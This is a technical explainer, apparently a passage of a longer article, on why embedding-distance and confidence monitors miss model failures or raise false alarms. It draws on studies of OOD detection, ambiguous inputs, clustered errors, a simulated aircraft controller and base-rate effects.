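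In four settings where Eshra and colleagues also ran ordinary random sampling, the average RARETRAP estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from that sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

The inputs with the most unusual embeddings aren't necessarily the ones that cause the most unusual behaviour. A monitor that uses ordinary text as its reference set would probably flag nearly all of these prompts, because they are random strings of tokens. Every flag would correctly predict a runaway response for Phi-4-reasoning, but only about 4 in 1,000 would for Qwen3-14B with prompts from Qwen3-0.6B.

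Eshra and colleagues also compared two ways of generating the points that become tokens, one that follows the mean and spread of the surrogate's token embeddings and one that ignores them. In three of four models, the first method led to longer and more repetitive responses. With Nemotron, its median response hit the length limit, compared with 592 tokens for the second method. With OLMo, the order reversed, at 70 tokens compared with 125. Because both methods turn their points into real tokens, this is only indirect evidence about distance, but it gives no reason to expect the worst behaviour at the points farthest from the real embeddings.

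## When do they miss failures or flag harmless inputs?

Unusual embeddings and failures don't always match, partly because of how classifiers learn. Even a perfect measure of distance would not fix that part of the mismatch. The rest comes from ambiguous or clustered inputs, the reference set, and the rarity of failures.

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart. Li and colleagues argue that it therefore doesn't push the classifier to learn features that separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Their network classified airplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs, whose features overlapped with those of the training classes, with an AUROC of only 0.537.

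To see how much a better score could help, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the embeddings of both normal and OOD images. This training used information that no real monitor has. Even so, the oracle could not cleanly separate held-out normal and OOD images on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call the gap between its AUROC and 1 irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD dataset, the gap was over 5 points even for the largest version of DINOv2.

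"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If unfamiliar embeddings surrounded the normal ones on all sides, the oracle would do no better than guessing, while a distance score would work well. This doesn't seem common, though, since the oracle consistently beat the best practical score in the comparison of network sizes.

Distance can also fail when the embeddings do differ, because it adds up displacements in every direction, including many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined normal and OOD embeddings and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the best result. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. That gain is a best case, because they used the OOD images to choose both the directions and their number.

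Irrelevant directions can make distance much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that, in the idealised 768-dimensional embedding, unfamiliar inputs differ from normal ones only by a shift of 2 standard deviations along one direction. Distance along that direction alone has an AUROC of 0.86. Over all 768 directions, the AUROC falls to 0.53, because the shift adds only 4 to the average squared distance, which already varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 39. With 32 directions, including the shifted one, the AUROC is about 0.63.

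An engineer can't choose the right directions in advance because they depend on which unfamiliar inputs arrive. The 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photos of textures and on iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to discount irrelevant directions using only normal data, but on vision transformers it barely improved on the plain distance or did worse.

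Describing the normal data more accurately doesn't always improve detection. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix fitted to a ResNet-50's embeddings with the identity matrix, which assumes the data spread equally in every direction. Detection of ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved even though the description of the normal embeddings steadily worsened.

Another option is to train the classifier with an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like the normal classes.

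### From unfamiliar inputs to wrong answers

This argument is about OOD detection, and it fully applies to failure detection only when the unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes. A network with no label for dogs is wrong on every dog. But if a network's layers cancel out a change in brightness, the embeddings of bright and ordinary photos overlap because the network has handled the change well. An OOD detector then misses the bright photos, but a failure monitor is right to accept them.

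Overlap is a problem for a failure monitor when the overlapping inputs need different answers. If two such inputs have the same embedding, the last layer gives them the same answer, so at least one answer is wrong. No score computed from that embedding, including MSP, can identify which one.

Different images sometimes have nearly identical embeddings in practice. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for image pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but below 0.6 in DINOv2. A benchmark built from such pairs covers nine kinds of difference, including the direction an object faces and the number of objects. According to *un²CLIP* (2025), fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder improved its average score on this benchmark, so engineers can reduce the overlap.

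*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) finds errors in text-to-image systems by looking for prompts with different meanings but similar CLIP embeddings. In manual checks, more than 60% of the examples from pairs with a similarity above 0.88 were failures. The warning sign is that two embeddings are too close together, which a monitor that looks for distant embeddings would miss.

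Some failures that seem to come from overlapping embeddings arise after the embedding is computed. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings were above 80% accurate at detecting whether a scene contained a red sphere, with up to 35 objects in the scene. The image embeddings contain this information, even though CLIP often fails to match such combinations of colour and shape to the right caption.

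Even a perfect OOD detector, like the one Guérin and colleagues simulated, may catch only a small share of a model's errors, because the model also makes errors on familiar inputs. The share depends on how many unfamiliar images arrive. A network with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If 10,000 images of new classes also arrive and the network gets them all wrong, a perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only 100 arrive, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%.

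The best monitor also depends on whether the goal is to detect errors or OOD images. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 combinations of network and OOD dataset, and the rankings differed between the two goals. The monitor that draws boxes around embeddings clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out in the same way at catching OOD images.

### Ambiguous inputs in dense regions

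Density scores can miss inputs that are hard because two answers are plausible, since these inputs can lie where training data are plentiful. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions along a line, with means at −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. At the midpoint, any classifier is wrong half the time, while at either mean the best classifier is wrong 12% of the time. But the density of the data is 0.242 at the midpoint and 0.226 at the means, so a density score would treat inputs at the midpoint as slightly more typical.

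*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) presents a way to make ambiguous inputs by generating images halfway between two classes. After networks trained on some of these images, so that they were no longer unfamiliar, accuracy was 53% on ambiguous digits and 51% on ambiguous clothing, compared with 97% and 88% on ordinary digits and clothing. The correct class was among the network's top two answers for 98% of the ambiguous digits and 94% of the ambiguous clothing.

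In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues found that ambiguous and clear digits had overlapping embedding densities, but the entropy of the class probabilities separated them. As the training set grew, the density at the test images rose while the entropy stayed about the same. More data can therefore make an ambiguous input look more familiar without making it easier to classify.

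Ambiguity can also cause false alarms, mainly from confidence scores. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, and Li and colleagues found that networks were much less certain about these photos. If a photo shows a desk and a computer, a user may accept either answer, but the low confidence can still trigger a flag.

### Errors that form their own clusters

When a model fails systematically on a large group of similar inputs, a distance score can rate those inputs as ordinary. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) used a method called Barlow to search for such groups. They examined a ResNet-50 on its ImageNet training images, about 1,300 per class. A second network, trained to resist small changes to its input, supplied features that are easier for people to interpret. For each class, Barlow selected the 20 features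 most informative about errors and used them to build a small decision tree.

For purses, the best feature seemed to respond to a buckle. The network misclassified 30.9% of all purses, but 41.8% of those with a low value for this feature. The low-value group contained 64% of the errors on purses. These figures imply that it contained 47% of all purses, and that the error rate among the rest was 21%. A group that makes up almost half of a class can't be in its tail, and a new purse without a buckle will tend to have hundreds of similar training images nearby.

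In a second example, the network was wrong 20.9% of the time when it answered "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog. When no collar was visible, it was wrong 31.8% of the time, so flagging every such image would give false positives for the other 68.2%. By the same calculation, images without a visible collar made up about 30% of the "Rhodesian ridgeback" answers.

With a single split per class, Barlow found groups like these in 60% of classes, counting only groups that had an error rate at least 10 points above average and contained at least a fifth of the errors. When it grouped images by the network's answer instead of the true class, the figure was 21%. Some of the differences may be overstated, because Barlow picked the most informative features and measured their effect on the same images.

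Knowing which group an input belongs to isn't enough to flag it reliably. For example, flagging every purse without a buckle would be wrong 58% of the time. Singla and colleagues intend their explanations to guide repairs, such as collecting more photos of dogs without collars, not to predict failures.

### Similar images, different outcomes

Two almost identical images can have different consequences in a system that acts on its predictions. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) studied a simulated Cessna that taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing. A network estimates the plane's heading and distance from the centreline, and a simple rule turns these estimates into steering. The researchers computed the starting positions from which the plane would eventually leave the runway, then labelled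 each camera image according to whether the plane would do so from that position.

Two images taken just inside and just outside the boundary of the dangerous region look nearly the same, but only one leads to failure. Distance scores are unlikely to separate such a pair. A detector trained on the labelled images made most of its mistakes near this boundary.

The size of the network's error also predicted failures poorly. From some positions, its estimates were far off, but the steering later corrected for them and the plane stayed on the runway. The plane also ran off the runway from some positions where the estimates were nearly right. An ensemble of five networks, which flags images when their estimates disagree, missed some failures where all five were confidently wrong and flagged some safe positions.

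Unusual conditions sometimes prevented a failure. From one starting position in the morning, the network misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline and steered the plane off. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the plane taxied safely. From another position, the plane succeeded in the morning but failed at night because the centreline wasn't visible in the camera image. A monitor that used daytime images as its reference set might flag both night runs, although only the second failed.

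Training a detector on labelled failures didn't remove these problems. Chakraborty and colleagues trained theirs on morning and night images from three airports and tested it on evening images from those airports and two new ones. With a threshold set to catch 99.5% of failures, it caught 99.2% on average, and 89.8% of its decisions were correct. At San Francisco, one of the new airports, it caught 99.9% of failures but was right on only 72.3% of images in clear weather. Nearly all of its mistakes there must have been false alarms, so it wrongly flagged over a quarter of the images. It also did badly on failures caused by yellow lines, which were absent from the runways in its training data.

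People can also deliberately construct inputs that a model gets wrong but whose embeddings look ordinary.

### When the reference set is wrong

Every distance depends on which inputs the engineer counts as normal, and it is often unclear which ones to choose. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) uses the example of a system that recognises runways during landing. Normal could mean the distribution of the training images or that of all feasible runway pictures on approach. The wider definition is closer to what the system has to handle, but no finite training set covers all of it, so the model may make unexpected errors on new inputs that count as normal.

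A reference set can also contain the errors that the monitor is supposed to catch. Guérin and colleagues plotted the embeddings of four CIFAR-10 classes and found that misclassified training images were often outliers. A few of these can greatly enlarge the region that a monitor accepts. If the correctly classified cats have values between 2 and 6 on some coordinate, one misclassified cat at 15 raises the upper limit of the accepted range from 6 to 15, and the monitor will then accept a new image at 10.

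Removing misclassified images fixes this case but does little about clustered errors. About 615 of the roughly 1,300 purses in the training set are in the group without a visible buckle, and the network classifies about 360 of those correctly. Those 360 remain after an engineer removes the misclassified ones, so a kNN monitor with k = 50 will still tend to find plenty of close neighbours for a new purse of this kind.

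Reference sets also go out of date. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the embeddings of all its scans may move, and the monitor may flag scans that the network still segments well. The hospital can stop the alarms by adding new scans to the reference set. But if nobody checks the segmentations first, the hospital will add failures too, and the monitor will treat similar failures as normal. Retraining the network changes the embeddings of old scans as well, so the engineer has to recompute the reference set and the threshold.

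### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when failures are rare, as with rare OOD inputs. Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs, and a detector flags 90% of those failures and 5% of the inputs the model handles correctly. Among 10,000 inputs, the detector flags 90 of the 100 failures and 495 of the other 9,900 inputs. Only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, or about 15%.

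This detector is better than most in the experiments so far. If the scores of failures and correct answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread, its AUROC is about 0.98. MSP had an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 in Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests. Under the same assumption, a score with that AUROC catches about 67% of failures at a false alarm rate of 5%, and about 12% of the inputs it flags are failures.

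If 10% of inputs fail, 67% of the first detector's flags are correct. If half fail, as in some robot tests, 95% are correct. To make half the flags correct at a failure rate of 1%, an engineer would have to lower the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% while still catching 90% of failures. A test set with many failures can therefore mislead engineers about how the monitor will perform in use.

A detector can still be useful when only 15% of the inputs it flags fail. About 0.1% of the unflagged inputs fail (10 of 9,415), so a flagged input is about 145 times as likely to fail as an unflagged one. A radiologist would have to check six or seven flagged scans to find one bad segmentation, which may be acceptable.

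False alarms do more harm when the system has no safe way to stop. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a self-driving car on a highway can't pause its perception whenever an image looks unfamiliar. A milder response makes false alarms easier to tolerate. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, the Cessna slowed by 0.01 metres per second each time the detector flagged an image, and the share of starting conditions that led off the runway fell from 25.8% to 14.8%.

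### Adding scores, encoders and labels

One response is to combine scores that fail in different ways. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a softmax layer can learn to assign low confidence to a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, but its confidence doesn't reliably fall on inputs far from the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore use the entropy of the class probabilities to detect ambiguous inputs and the density of the embeddings to detect unfamiliar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, density detected photos of house numbers with an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 94.4% for entropy. For detecting CIFAR-100 images, the figures were 91.3% and 89.4%.

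Li and colleagues are less optimistic about combining scores. They found that adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. CANARY's gains over MSP in error detection were also small. Both scores depend on the same embedding, so combining them can't recover a difference that the embedding has lost.

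Changing the encoder can recover it. Mukhoti and colleagues constrain the network during training so that the distance between two embeddings stays roughly in proportion to the distance between the inputs:

K_L d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖e(x₁) − e(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U d(x₁, x₂).

Here d is a distance between inputs, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit is meant to stop the network from placing very different inputs close together. In the paper's test, two unconstrained networks placed images of clothing among the digits they had learned, while a constrained ResNet-18 kept the clothing and digits apart. The networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. The constraint helps only if d reflects differences that matter. Two images that differ in a few important pixels can still have nearly the same embedding.

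A monitor can instead use a separate encoder and leave the model unchanged. DINOv2 separates the image pairs that CLIP confuses, but the search selected those pairs because DINOv2 separates them. The reverse search might find pairs that only CLIP separates. A second encoder can also cause false alarms by responding to differences that don't affect the model's answer.

The most direct check is to label a random sample of flagged and unflagged inputs from actual use. In the example with 585 flags, labelling 200 of them would estimate the share that are correct with a standard error of at most about 2.6 percentage points. Estimating how many failures the monitor misses is much harder, because we would expect only about one failure among 1,000 random unflagged inputs. If the sample contains one, we would estimate that the monitor misses about 9 failures in all and catches 91%, but if it contains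 three by chance, the estimate changes to 28 missed and 76% caught.

An engineer can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where missed failures seem likely, such as among unflagged inputs with fairly low confidence or in a group with known problems. The engineer then has to weight each failure in inverse proportion to its chance of being sampled. If purses without buckles are ten times as likely to be sampled as other inputs, each failure among them counts one tenth as much.
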